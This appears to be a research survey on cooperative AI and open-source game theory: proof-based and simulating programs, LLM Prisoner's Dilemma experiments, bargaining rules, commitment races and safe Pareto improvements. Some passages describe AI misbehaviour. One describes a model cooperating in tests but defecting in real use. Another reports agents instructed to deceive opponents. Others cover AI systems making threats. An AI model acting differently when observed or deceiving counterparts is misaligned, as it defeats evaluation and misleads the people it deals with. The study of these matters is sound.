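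Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself in other programming languages, and even with some that use a different proof system. But it also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 3 when it could have had 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. It looks for the second proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs the extra assumption because a FairBot defects when its search for a proof fails, and Peano arithmetic cannot prove that a search for a proof in Peano arithmetic will fail.

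### Limits on the length of proofs

A real program has to stop searching for proofs at some point. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, studied two programs that look only for proofs of up to k symbols. DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation") is FairBot with this limit, and CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection") has the opposite default.

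When k is large, two CUPODs defect against each other and two DUPOCs cooperate, even though CUPOD seems the nicer program because it gives opponents the benefit of the doubt and never exploits them. A proof that two CUPODs defect would make them defect, and by Löb's theorem this is enough to imply that such a proof exists. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science students and faculty what two DUPOCs would do, around 95% expected the programs to exhaust their proof search and defect.

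These results require a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch proved in 2016. It applies to proof systems that can write the number k in roughly log k symbols and can check their own proofs using limited resources. It also requires k to be large enough. With k = 10, for example, CUPOD cooperates with a program that always defects, because even a proof that this program defects takes more than ten symbols.

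Nobody has calculated how large k must be for two DUPOCs to cooperate. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists this as an open problem and suggests tabulating the smallest sufficient k for simple pairs of programs. Running time also depends on the order in which the programs search for proofs. Critch and colleagues note that two DUPOCs that happened to try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second, whereas trying every string in alphabetical order takes exponentially long.

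In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) wrote the bounded theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines. Earlier work had assumed that the work a system needs to verify its own proofs is proportional to their length. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for a specific system and showed that this bound is enough for Löb's theorem.

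Duclaux and colleagues also settled what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns one program into the other, which suggests that they should make opposite moves. Critch and colleagues could not rely on this symmetry because a proof system might treat the two words differently. Duclaux and colleagues defined a system that treats them exactly alike, so swapping the words throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two programs' proof searches must therefore both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, DUPOC would cooperate with a defector, which it never does. So both fail, and DUPOC defects while CUPOD cooperates, for every k.

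Another result corrects an example in the 2022 paper, a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues expected this program to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that for large k it defects against every opponent. In logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that the program defects would also prove the "if" statement, which would cause the program to defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the program does defect. The program's designer presumably meant it to check what the opponent would do in response to cooperation, and the logical "if" does not express that.

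The outcomes of some very simple matches are still unknown. In one, DUPOC plays a program that cooperates unless it can prove, within k symbols, that its opponent is CUPOD. That program plainly cooperates with DUPOC, but DUPOC cooperates in return only if it can prove, also within k symbols, that the other program's search fails. It is unknown whether a proof that short exists, and Duclaux and colleagues show that finding one would answer an open question about how long a system's proofs of its own limited consistency must be.

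### Simulating the opponent

A program could also run its opponent's code and copy the move it makes. Two such programs would fall into the endless loop described in the previous section, but a small random element breaks it. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the opponent playing against it and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without running another, and every level above copies it, so both programs always cooperate. With ε = 0.05, this takes 20 runs on average.

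The random element does little harm. Against an opponent that cooperates with probability q, the simulating program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. The opponent then earns 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q, which is highest at q = 1 as long as ε is below 2/3. With ε = 0.05, an opponent that always cooperates earns 3 and one that always defects earns 1.15. Levine reports that supporters consider simulation more robust and less mind-bending than proof. But simulation requires that the opponent's program take little enough computation to run many times.

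### When an agent may be the simulation

A simulated program may run twice, once in the simulation and once for real. If both runs receive the same input, the program cannot tell which one it is in. The probability it assigns to being in each run is a self-locating belief, and it can affect what the program should do.

In the trust game, player 1 has $10 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If sent, the money triples to $30, and player 2 either keeps it all or returns $12. Player 2 does better by keeping it all, so player 1 sends nothing, and they miss the outcome where player 1 gets $12 and player 2 gets $18. Now suppose player 2 is an AI agent that cares only about its principal's real money. Player 1 runs the agent's program first and sends the $10 only if the simulated agent returns $12.

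An evidential agent returns the $12, because both runs will make the same choice, and returning earns $18 while keeping earns nothing. A causal agent has to consider whether it is in the simulation or in reality. In the simulation, keeping the money would lose the $18 that the real run would otherwise earn, assuming that run returns the $12. In reality, keeping the money gains $12. The causal agent therefore returns the $12 if it thinks the probability that it is in the simulation is above 12/30, or 40%. With one simulated run and one real one, the natural probability is 50%, so it returns the money.

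The right probability is less obvious if player 1 sometimes runs the program twice and sends the money only if both runs return $12, but at other times sends it without checking. Philosophers debate two rules for such cases, mostly using the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a coin toss decides whether someone wakes once or twice with no memory of having woken before. "Thirding" gives each possibility more weight the more runs it contains. "Halving" keeps the original chance of a check and divides it among the runs that a check would involve. The table assumes that the causal agent expects its other runs to return the money.

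| Chance of a check | Always returning earns | Always keeping earns, on average | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $18 | $15 | Returns if thirding, keeps if halving | Returns with either rule |
| 30% | $18 | $21 | Keeps with either rule | Returns if thirding, keeps if halving |

At a 50% chance of a check, a causal agent that thirds assigns probability 1/2 to being simulated, which is above the 40% threshold. If it halves, it assigns 1/3 and makes the less profitable choice. At a 30% chance of a check, an evidential agent that thirds puts the chance at 46% when it considers keeping the money. It therefore values keeping at about $16, which is too low, and wrongly returns the $12. If it halves, it gets the correct value of $21.

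In this game, a causal agent does better by thirding and an evidential agent by halving. The evidential agent assumes that all its runs act alike and so takes them all into account, which means that giving extra weight to possibilities with more runs counts those runs twice. The causal agent considers only the effect of its present run and needs the extra weight to make up for the others. A designer who specifies a decision rule without the matching way of assigning probabilities, or the reverse, can get an agent that reasons consistently and still loses money.

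### When players can see only part of each other

Unlike short programs that search for proofs, language models behave according to billions of numerical weights. Nobody can prove much about what those weights will do, and companies seldom show them to competitors. Even ordinary programs are hard to analyse. In a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code, the top three finishers ignored their opponents' code and played at random, as Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*.

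Partial knowledge of an opponent's code can be enough, depending on what it reveals. Duclaux and colleagues give each program a signal about its opponent instead of the full code. They prove that the signal does not change the possible pure-equilibrium outcomes if both players can switch to a program that acts differently but sends the same signal. Black-box testing has this weakness. A model that can tell a test from a real interaction can cooperate in every test and defect in real interactions, so the test results give an opponent no reason to cooperate.

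When signals do track behaviour, cooperation can appear suddenly as the signals become more informative. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations drawn from eight programs, in which the more successful programs became more common. They varied how much of the uncertainty about an opponent's identity the signal removed, and how confident a program had to be before cooperating. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. The threshold was 14% for programs that required 50% confidence, and 100% for those that required certainty. These figures depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about the unresolved matches described above. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however much uncertainty the signal removes.

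A score for how similarly two agents decide is a simpler signal. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* defines an equilibrium for agents that use such a score. If one agent considers changing its strategy, it assumes that the other will make the same change with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. At b = 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. At b = 1, the agents must choose the best strategy for both to follow. With this report's payoffs, mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is the only such equilibrium when b is above 1/3.

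For two players, any such equilibrium falls short of the best common strategy by at most 1 − b times the range of payoffs. With b = 0.95 and payoffs from 0 to 4, that is 0.2. The guarantee weakens quickly in larger groups because it depends on everyone changing together. With five players and b = 0.9, the factor 1 − b becomes 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. The concept also assumes some evidential reasoning, since a causal reasoner would defect at any score.

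### Tests on language models

The same paper tested how nine language models respond to similarity scores. Each model played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma after being told how similar it and its opponent were, on a scale from 0% to 100%. Each decision was sampled ten times. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. With a score, six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change had occurred by 60% to 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80%, but never at 100%.

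The models' written reasoning suggests that they mostly cooperated out of self-interest. Arguments about maximising their own payoff were common throughout, superrational arguments appeared in up to 96% of cases at high scores, and appeals to the common good were rare. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat its opponent as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, which is the causal view. The paper also cites Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tend to view evidential decision theory more favourably. Oesterheld and colleagues first reported this trend in 2025.

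However, the models were poor at judging whether a score was relevant. They behaved much the same whether the score supposedly came from moral dilemmas, science questions or personality tests. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that agreement on random coin tosses and die rolls was irrelevant, and even they sometimes cooperated when such a score reached 100%. Three models sometimes cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. An evidential reasoner should cooperate only if the score is evidence about the opponent's choice in this game, so much of this behaviour looks more like responding to a suggestion than applying decision theory. A dishonest opponent could exploit it by inventing a score.

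The choice of test also affected the result when the researchers calculated real scores and had the models play each other. With scores based on answers to moral questions, the models got about 73% of the possible gain from cooperation. With scores based on a difficult general-knowledge exam, they got under 2%, because their answers differed so much that the models defected almost every time. The paper cites another 2026 study, by Za, Panos and Cuheln, in which cooperation depended on whether models expected their opponent to reason as they did, not on whether both ran on the same model.

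Glass replaced source code with plain-language documents of up to 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words). In each round, one player decides whether to share a sum of 60 equally or take it all, and Claude Opus 4.6 reads both players' documents and applies the decision-maker's strategy. Each of the nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, in both roles. The winner, Mirror, shares only with strategies that would share with it. The unconditional sharer came eighth. The strategy that always takes came last because only the unconditional sharer shared with it.

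Two Mirrors raise the same circularity as two FairBots, since sharing and taking are both consistent with their instructions. Claude resolved it by sharing, without needing a proof. Such judgement can handle differences in wording that would stop CliqueBot from cooperating, but it leads to occasional misreadings. The tournament, however, guarantees that each document controls its player's decisions. A company that publishes a cooperative strategy for its agent does not guarantee this, so a reader would still need some way to verify that the agent follows it.

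In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the actual code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' class names were hidden, and 84% when all the names in the code were scrambled. Newer models are much better at programming, so current ones would probably score higher.

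Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten stages, the agents saw the opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which played ten rounds. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of honest agents and populations of deceptive ones were both stable. In a more complicated game where agents collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff-maximisers took over the population.

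The programs relied on reading the opponent's code much more in the first stage than afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they became simpler and settled on variants of Tit-for-Tat, which needs only the opponent's past moves. Most of the cooperation in this experiment therefore probably came from repeated play rather than from reading code.

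## Choosing among equilibria, and the problem of conflicting commitments

Repeated play, readable code and suitable starting beliefs can all make cooperation an equilibrium, but they usually make many other outcomes equilibria too. Equilibrium selection is the problem of choosing which equilibrium to play when a game has several. Telling agents to "cooperate" does not solve it, because several equilibria may count as cooperative but divide the gains differently.

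### The folk theorem

The folk theorem is a family of results about infinitely repeated games. If the players are patient enough, any average payoffs they could produce can arise in equilibrium, provided each player gets more than the others could hold it to by working together against it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a player can hold its opponent to 1 a round, but no lower, by always defecting. Any achievable pair of averages that are both above 1 can therefore arise in equilibrium. In one such equilibrium, player 2 always cooperates, while player 1 defects in odd-numbered rounds and cooperates in even-numbered ones. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. Over a long game, player 1 averages about 3.5 and player 2 about 1.5, and neither gains by departing if the chance of another round is at least about 0.77. The outcome is unequal but efficient,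 since no other pattern gives one player more without giving the other less. Swapping the players' roles gives an equilibrium that favours player 2.

If each principal trains its agent on the equilibrium that favours it, both agents defect in round 1. Each treats the other's defection as a departure from the equilibrium it was trained on, so both defect from then on and earn 1 a round. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that if every player follows an equilibrium slightly better for itself than for the others, the resulting combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

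Finding a good equilibrium can also take too much computation. For a two-player game written as a payoff table, finding the best Nash equilibrium is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Finding any equilibrium at all is easier, though still hard in general. Repeating the game makes this easier for two players, because the folk theorem also provides a way to calculate equilibria, but games with three or more players are more complicated.

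Conitzer and Oesterheld add that standard learning algorithms tend to settle on mutual defection even where better equilibria exist. Cooperation can also be fragile. In one model they describe, players interact on a social network, and news of a defection spreads from neighbour to neighbour. As conditions in the model changed gradually, the largest group able to sustain cooperation shrank suddenly from everyone to no one.

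A designer who controls all the agents can pick one good equilibrium and design every agent to play its part in it, but if the agents have different principals, those principals need to agree on a rule for choosing an equilibrium.

### Three rules for dividing a gain

Economists have proposed several such rules. Each uses the set of payoffs the players could agree on and the disagreement payoffs, d₁ and d₂, that they get if they fail to agree. A player's gain is its payoff minus its disagreement payoff.

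- The Nash solution maximises the product of the gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the Pareto-optimal agreement at which the players' gains are in the same ratio as the largest gains each could hope for.
- The egalitarian solution is the Pareto-optimal agreement that makes the smaller of the two gains as large as possible.

Suppose two companies' agents are dividing a joint profit. Their payoffs can sum to at most 10, agent 2 can get at most 6 because it has no use for more, and both get 0 if they disagree. The Nash solution maximises the product of their payoffs, u₁(10 − u₁), which is largest at u₁ = 5, so it gives (5, 5). The egalitarian solution is also (5, 5). The largest possible gains are 10 for agent 1 and 6 for agent 2, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the 10 in that ratio and gives (6.25, 3.75). Maximising the total doesn't single out one agreement,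 because every agreement that uses all 10 has the same total.

If player 2 could use the full 10, all three rules would give (5, 5), so they differ only in whether the limit on player 2 should change the result. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) lists the principles behind each answer. The Nash solution satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing agreements nobody would have chosen leaves the result unchanged. The limit removes only agreements that give player 2 more than 6, so the Nash solution stays at (5, 5).

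The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies resource monotonicity instead, so better options never make a player worse off. The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose the best agreements lie on straight lines from (0, 10) to (7.5, 7.5) and on to (10, 0), and the Nash solution is (7.5, 7.5). If an agreement worth (10, 7) becomes available, along with lotteries between it and the others, the Nash solution moves to (10, 7) and player 2 loses half a unit. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would rise from 7.5 to about 7.7 for each player.

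The egalitarian solution satisfies both principles, but it requires a common scale for the two players' payoffs. In the original example, doubling the numbers that represent player 2's payoffs does not change the other two solutions, but it moves the egalitarian one to an agreement worth (6.67, 3.33) in the old units.

Each rule can be reasonably defended, so two principals can sincerely hold different ones. If player 1 insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and player 2 on the Nash solution, they demand 6.25 and 5. These demands total 11.25, which is too much, so both get nothing. If each insisted on the rule that favours the other, they would ask for only 8.75 in total, and their demands would be compatible.

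### Normative disagreement in trained agents

Stastny and colleagues use the term normative disagreement for cases where separately trained agents follow incompatible principles of this kind. Their simplest example is a version of the Battle of the Sexes in which two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one player gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2, and if they choose differently, both get nothing. Maximizing the total payoff favors Bach, while maximizing the lower payoff favors Stravinsky. Maximizing the product of the average payoffs favors tossing a coin that both can see, which gives averages of 3 and 1.5. If the payoffs were instead 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, every impartial rule would accept the coin toss. Serious disagreement between reasonable principles therefore requires an asymmetric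 game.

The researchers trained agents on four games. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid each have one obvious way to cooperate. The repeated concert game and a modified coin game have several, and each player prefers a different one. With one training method, each agent accounted for how its own learning would change its opponent's learning. With the other, an agent learned a policy that maximised a chosen welfare function, and it punished opponents who departed from that policy.

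The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs. When there was one obvious way to cooperate, the agents typically found it. In the other two games, they did slightly worse with a new partner that had the same welfare function, and much worse with one that had a different function. In the modified coin game, some agents punished opponents that were following another impartial rule, because they treated the difference as cheating.

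To fix this, Stastny and colleagues gave agents a set of acceptable welfare functions. If such an agent finds that its opponent is following a different function, it picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that it can't explain in this way. In the modified coin game, a score of 1 meant the best possible result by one of the welfare functions used. An agent that maximised total payoff scored 0.12 when paired with one whose function also penalised inequality. The score rose to 0.69 if only the second agent accepted both functions, and to 0.91 if only the first did. When the two functions were swapped between the players, even agents that accepted only one function scored 0.92, probably because each agent's rule then favoured the other, as in the demands that total 8.75.

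A flexible agent that accepts either rule ends up following whichever one an inflexible opponent insists on. Stastny and colleagues show that some trade-off between flexibility and exploitability is unavoidable. Suppose the two solutions in the bargaining example are both equilibria, and each player follows the one it prefers. Player 1 cannot get more than 5, since otherwise it would have had a reason to depart from the Nash equilibrium. Player 2 cannot get more than 3.75, for the corresponding reason. A policy that lets an opponent do better than this is exploitable, because it gives the opponent a reason to abandon the equilibrium.

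These agents knew each other's rewards, and the researchers had written the list of acceptable functions by hand. Stastny and colleagues suggest that systems that can discuss principles might settle some disagreements by argument. A later section covers AI agents that bargained over a performance contest. Much of the theoretical work since 2021 has been on reducing the harm from clashes without first settling which rule is fair.

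### Commitment races

Clashes become more likely when players can commit in advance. Suppose player 1 visibly commits to rejecting any agreement that gives it less than 9. Player 2 can now have 1 or nothing, so it takes 1. If player 2 commits first, it can demand 6 and leave player 1 with 4. Each player therefore does much better by committing first. If both commit before either sees the other's commitment, their demands total 15 and both get nothing.

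Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that advanced AI systems could fall into this trap. The argument concerns agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible commitment because resisting would only leave it worse off, and it makes commitments whenever it expects others to give in. It therefore has a reason to commit early, before it has thought carefully about what to commit to. An agent counts as earlier if the other learns of its commitment before choosing, which need not match the order in time.

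Commitments can conflict even when the agents are not greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand beyond the Nash solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. In the bargaining example, player 2 would regard player 1's demand for 6.25 as bullying, player 1 would regard player 2's demand for 5 as bullying, and both would believe they were defending themselves.

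The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a similar case in its research agenda. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, and they may both lock in the demand during that delay. A clause that cancels the commitment if the demands clash may not solve this, because an opponent that knows of the clause can make a high demand and wait for the cancellation.

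A threat is a commitment to harm someone who does not comply, and carrying it out usually harms the threatener too. Suppose player 1 can commit to an action that, if they fail to agree, will lower player 2's payoff by four units and player 1's by one. The disagreement payoffs change from (0, 0) to (−1, −4), and the Nash solution moves from (5, 5) to (6.5, 3.5). Player 1 gains 1.5 without carrying out the threat. A fair-looking bargaining rule does not prevent this if it starts from the disagreement payoffs, because a player can then gain by making disagreement worse for the other side. A player that commits in advance to ignoring threats removes the reason for making them, but if the threatener has already committed too, the threat is carried out.

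### Replies

One reply is that a sensible agent would refuse unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable. If player 2 considers (5, 5) fair and player 1 demands 6.25, player 2 can accept with a probability just under 5/6.25, or 80%. Player 1 then expects slightly less than 5 and gains nothing by asking for more, however early it committed. If player 1 sincerely considers the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fair and won't lower its demand, the players lose about a fifth of the surplus on average instead of all of it.

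This is the most promising of the simple replies, because it limits the damage even when the players disagree about fairness. But player 2 still has to commit to refusing, because once player 1 has made its demand, player 2 would do better by accepting every time. Researchers have also struggled to turn the example into a general decision rule, and nothing guarantees that training will produce agents that behave this way.

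Another reply is that a commitment can influence only those who learn about it. In the driving version of Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the oncoming driver to swerve, unless that driver is blindfolded. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligent system could resist pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now defends a narrower claim, that the proposal could keep a small conflict between commitments from escalating into disaster. Even if the blindfold worked perfectly, the players would be back at the original bargaining problem, where their demands could still total 11.25.

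Commitments can also help players cooperate if they are made gradually. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe games of disarmament, in which players take turns giving up options and check each step before taking the next. In general, determining whether this process can reach a good outcome is NP-hard. But if players can rule out mixed strategies, a result like the folk theorem shows that cooperation is always attainable. Software suits this approach because developers can take turns publishing code that restricts what their agents may do. However, the method requires time to check each step, and players in a commitment race have a reason not to wait.

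### Safe Pareto improvements

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) assume that principals cannot predict how their agents will bargain. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the agents' instructions that leaves every principal at least as well off, whatever the agents would have done under the original instructions.

In the bargaining example, suppose each agent demands what it would get under one of the two solutions.

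| | Player 2 demands 5 | Player 2 demands 3.75 |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands 6.25** | 0, 0 | 6.25, 3.75 |
| **Player 1 demands 5** | 5, 5 | 5, 3.75 |

The two efficient agreements are both equilibria, and the principals do not know whether their agents will reach either. They can proceed as follows.

1. They choose a fallback for clashes that both prefer to getting nothing, say 4 for player 1 and 3 for player 2.
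2. They instruct the agents to bargain as before and to value the fallback at 0 each, just as they would have valued getting nothing.
3. The agents now face the same payoff table as in the original game, so they should make the same demands.
4. If those demands are compatible, nothing has changed. If they clash, the principals get 4 and 3 instead of 0 and 0.

The principals never need to estimate the chance of a clash or decide which solution is fair. In the original game, player 1's agent does better by demanding 6.25 only if it thinks player 2's agent is less than 20% likely to demand 5. Without the second step, it would value the fallback at its true worth of 4, and this threshold would rise to about 56%. The agents would become more aggressive, and the improvement would no longer be safe.

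In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries both want to annex a desert with oil. If both send armies, they fight a war and each gets −3. If both send only their leaders, the dispute is harmless and each gets 1. The countries instruct their representatives to leave the armies at home but to treat a clash between leaders as if it were as bad as war. Without these instructions, the representatives might have played the game's symmetric equilibrium, in which each sends an army to claim the desert a quarter of the time and war breaks out one time in sixteen. In that case, the instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

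Each country's instructions must depend on the other's, since a country that disarmed unconditionally would invite an invasion. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that principals who submit programs that can read one another can implement any safe Pareto improvement in equilibrium, provided the agents' default play gives each principal at least the payoff the other could hold it to. Under the paper's assumptions, deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete. The problem becomes much easier if the principals can attach any achievable payoffs to newly created outcomes, as in the bargaining example.

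Surrogate goals apply the same idea to threats. Before negotiating, player 2 gives its agent a new goal that player 2 does not share, such as preventing some harmless event. The agent dislikes that event slightly more than the harm player 1 could otherwise threaten, and makes the same concessions to avoid it. Player 1 has no reason to object, because threatening the harmless event works at least as well. If the threat fails and player 1 carries it out, player 2 loses nothing it values.

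Later papers extend the method. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify only after the fact, as well as cases where players can credibly reveal how they would have played by default. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) studies a principal who chooses which game a group of agents will play. The principal can sometimes rank two games using assumptions about how their outcomes correspond, without predicting the equilibrium of either.

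The third step in the list is the weakest. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that agents play games with the same structure in the same way, and that strictly dominated actions make no difference. Human players often use labels and context to coordinate, and Cobben and colleagues found in experiments that language models are sensitive to context too. If a model has information showing that a clash is harmless, it may not bargain as if the clash were a disaster, even if instructed to. The assumption is more plausible for an agent whose training has made it value the fallback at 0 than for one that has only been prompted to do so.

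Principals may also disagree about which improvement to choose. Player 1 would prefer a fallback of (6, 1) and player 2 one of (3, 5), so the original dispute can reappear as a dispute over fallbacks. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions a related gap that Oesterheld has identified. Showing that an improvement is better than the default for everyone does not explain why principals should choose it over an entirely different strategy. For example, principals who can agree on a fallback might instead agree on a split.

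### What players can guarantee themselves

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025; first version 2024) offers a partial solution to the problem of choosing an improvement. The players have probabilistic beliefs about one another, but these beliefs may be wrong. Each player submits the program that seems best given its own beliefs, so two players can clash because each expects the other to give way.

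The programs can read each other's code and renegotiate. Each contains a default strategy and a rule for which alternatives to accept if the defaults lead to a bad outcome. This rule can depend on the other program's rule. If the two sets of acceptable alternatives overlap, a selection procedure picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the default result stands. The players have to use the same selection procedure, but the paper shows that they have no reason to disagree about which one to use, because they can get any advantage of one procedure under another by choosing different sets of acceptable alternatives.

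By the paper's main theorem, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each player can extend its program without lowering its expected payoff. If all players do so, each gets at least what it would get in the efficient outcome that is worst for it. In one of the paper's examples, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, the third is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth nothing to either. Each principal gets at least 1 in every efficient outcome, so if both assistants extend their programs, each principal is guaranteed at least 1, even if each assistant starts by insisting on its principal's favourite slot.

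In the bargaining example, the efficient agreements range from (4, 6) to (10, 0), so player 1's lowest payoff among them is 4 and player 2's is 0. If the default demands clash, player 2's program adds agreements that give player 1 exactly 4, and player 1's program adds agreements that give player 2 exactly 0. The only agreement both programs add is (4, 0), so it becomes the fallback. Player 1 is better off than with no agreement, but player 2 still gets nothing.

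The guarantee is what a player would have left after conceding everything the other could use. Offering it is supposed to be harmless because Player 1 gets no more from the fallback than it would by giving in completely, so the fallback alone gives it no reason to hold out. For the same reason, the guarantee can be worthless to a player whose opponent could use the whole surplus. If the principals could first agree to consider only divisions between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the guarantee would rise to 5 and 3.75, but reaching that agreement would require them to settle part of their dispute about fairness.

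More rounds of renegotiation do not necessarily produce a better result. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that players can improve on the outcome in every round and still finish barely above the guarantee. This happens if each player offers only a little at a time because it expects the other to concede nearly everything in the last round.

### How strong are the assumptions?

The theorem requires players to be certain that nobody will treat them more harshly for being willing to renegotiate. The Center on Long-Term Risk supports this assumption by arguing that if player 2 offers a fallback only to opponents that have not raised their demands because of it, an opponent that raises them loses the fallback it was relying on. But an opponent might react to player 2's willingness to renegotiate without examining the conditions. The group also notes that the published program offers its fallback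 even to an opponent that bargains harder as a result. Player 1 could then count on 4 after a clash, and demanding 6.25 would become attractive in many more cases, as it did when the agent valued the fallback at its true worth. Making the offer conditional appears to solve this, although the group has not yet confirmed it formally.

A conditional offer works only if player 2 can check what player 1 would have demanded without the fallback. Programs that can read and run each other's code can make this check, but companies cannot yet do so with large language models. Surrogate goals may be easier to verify, since an opponent would need to confirm only that the agent's goal had changed and that the agent was in charge of the negotiation.

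DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that the players commit independently of one another, so their analysis leaves out the race to commit first. A player that moves first can announce that it will never renegotiate and hope that the other adapts. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument survives without this assumption, but the matter is not settled. The order of commitments also matters for surrogate goals. An agent that sets its demands after adopting a surrogate goal has something to lose if an opponent carries out a threat, whereas an agent that sets them beforehand might make reckless demands. A developer could also accidentally rule out surrogate goals, for instance by forbidding an AI system to change its values without human approval, even when no human is available to approve.

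Finally, the players must know each other's payoffs. In the bargaining example, both player 1's guarantee of 4 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depend on player 2 being able to use at most 6. If only player 2 knows this, it can claim that it can use all 10. Player 1's guarantee then falls to 0, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (6.25, 3.75) to (5, 5), so player 2 gains by lying even if both players have agreed on the rule.

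## Humans and AI systems as players in one game

In the bargaining example, player 2 could gain by lying about what it wanted, because the two players were rivals. A person using an AI assistant may instead be glad to say what they want but unable to write it down completely. Assistance games model this situation by making the person a player and giving the assistant the same payoff as the person, without telling the assistant what that payoff is.

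### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard version. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine watches someone act and infers the reward they are pursuing. This has two flaws. First, a robot that learns its owner wants coffee should not start wanting coffee itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently while the robot watches teaches it poorly, because they never stop to show it where the spare supplies are.

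The assistance game has these components:

- two players, a human and a robot
- a set of world states, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a reward function that pays both players the same amount and depends on a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants
- a prior over the starting state and θ, which both players know
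- a discount factor

At the start, only the human learns θ. After that, θ stays fixed, and both players see the state and each other's actions.

With a fixed reward, the designer must choose θ in advance, and any mistake stays in the system. In an assistance game, the designer supplies a probability distribution over possible values of θ, and the human's behaviour provides evidence about which value is right. The designer's criterion is the human's expected reward, which is also both players' payoff. In the terms of Sourbut and colleagues, individual alignment is therefore 1 by construction, even while the robot does not yet know θ.

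Because the human and the robot share a payoff, the human has a reason to teach the robot. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, a human who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that the human prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

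A robot that assumes its user is simply doing the task as well as possible will misread a user who is trying to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, using programs in place of people. Demonstrations designed to teach gave better results than expert demonstrations on all three measures.

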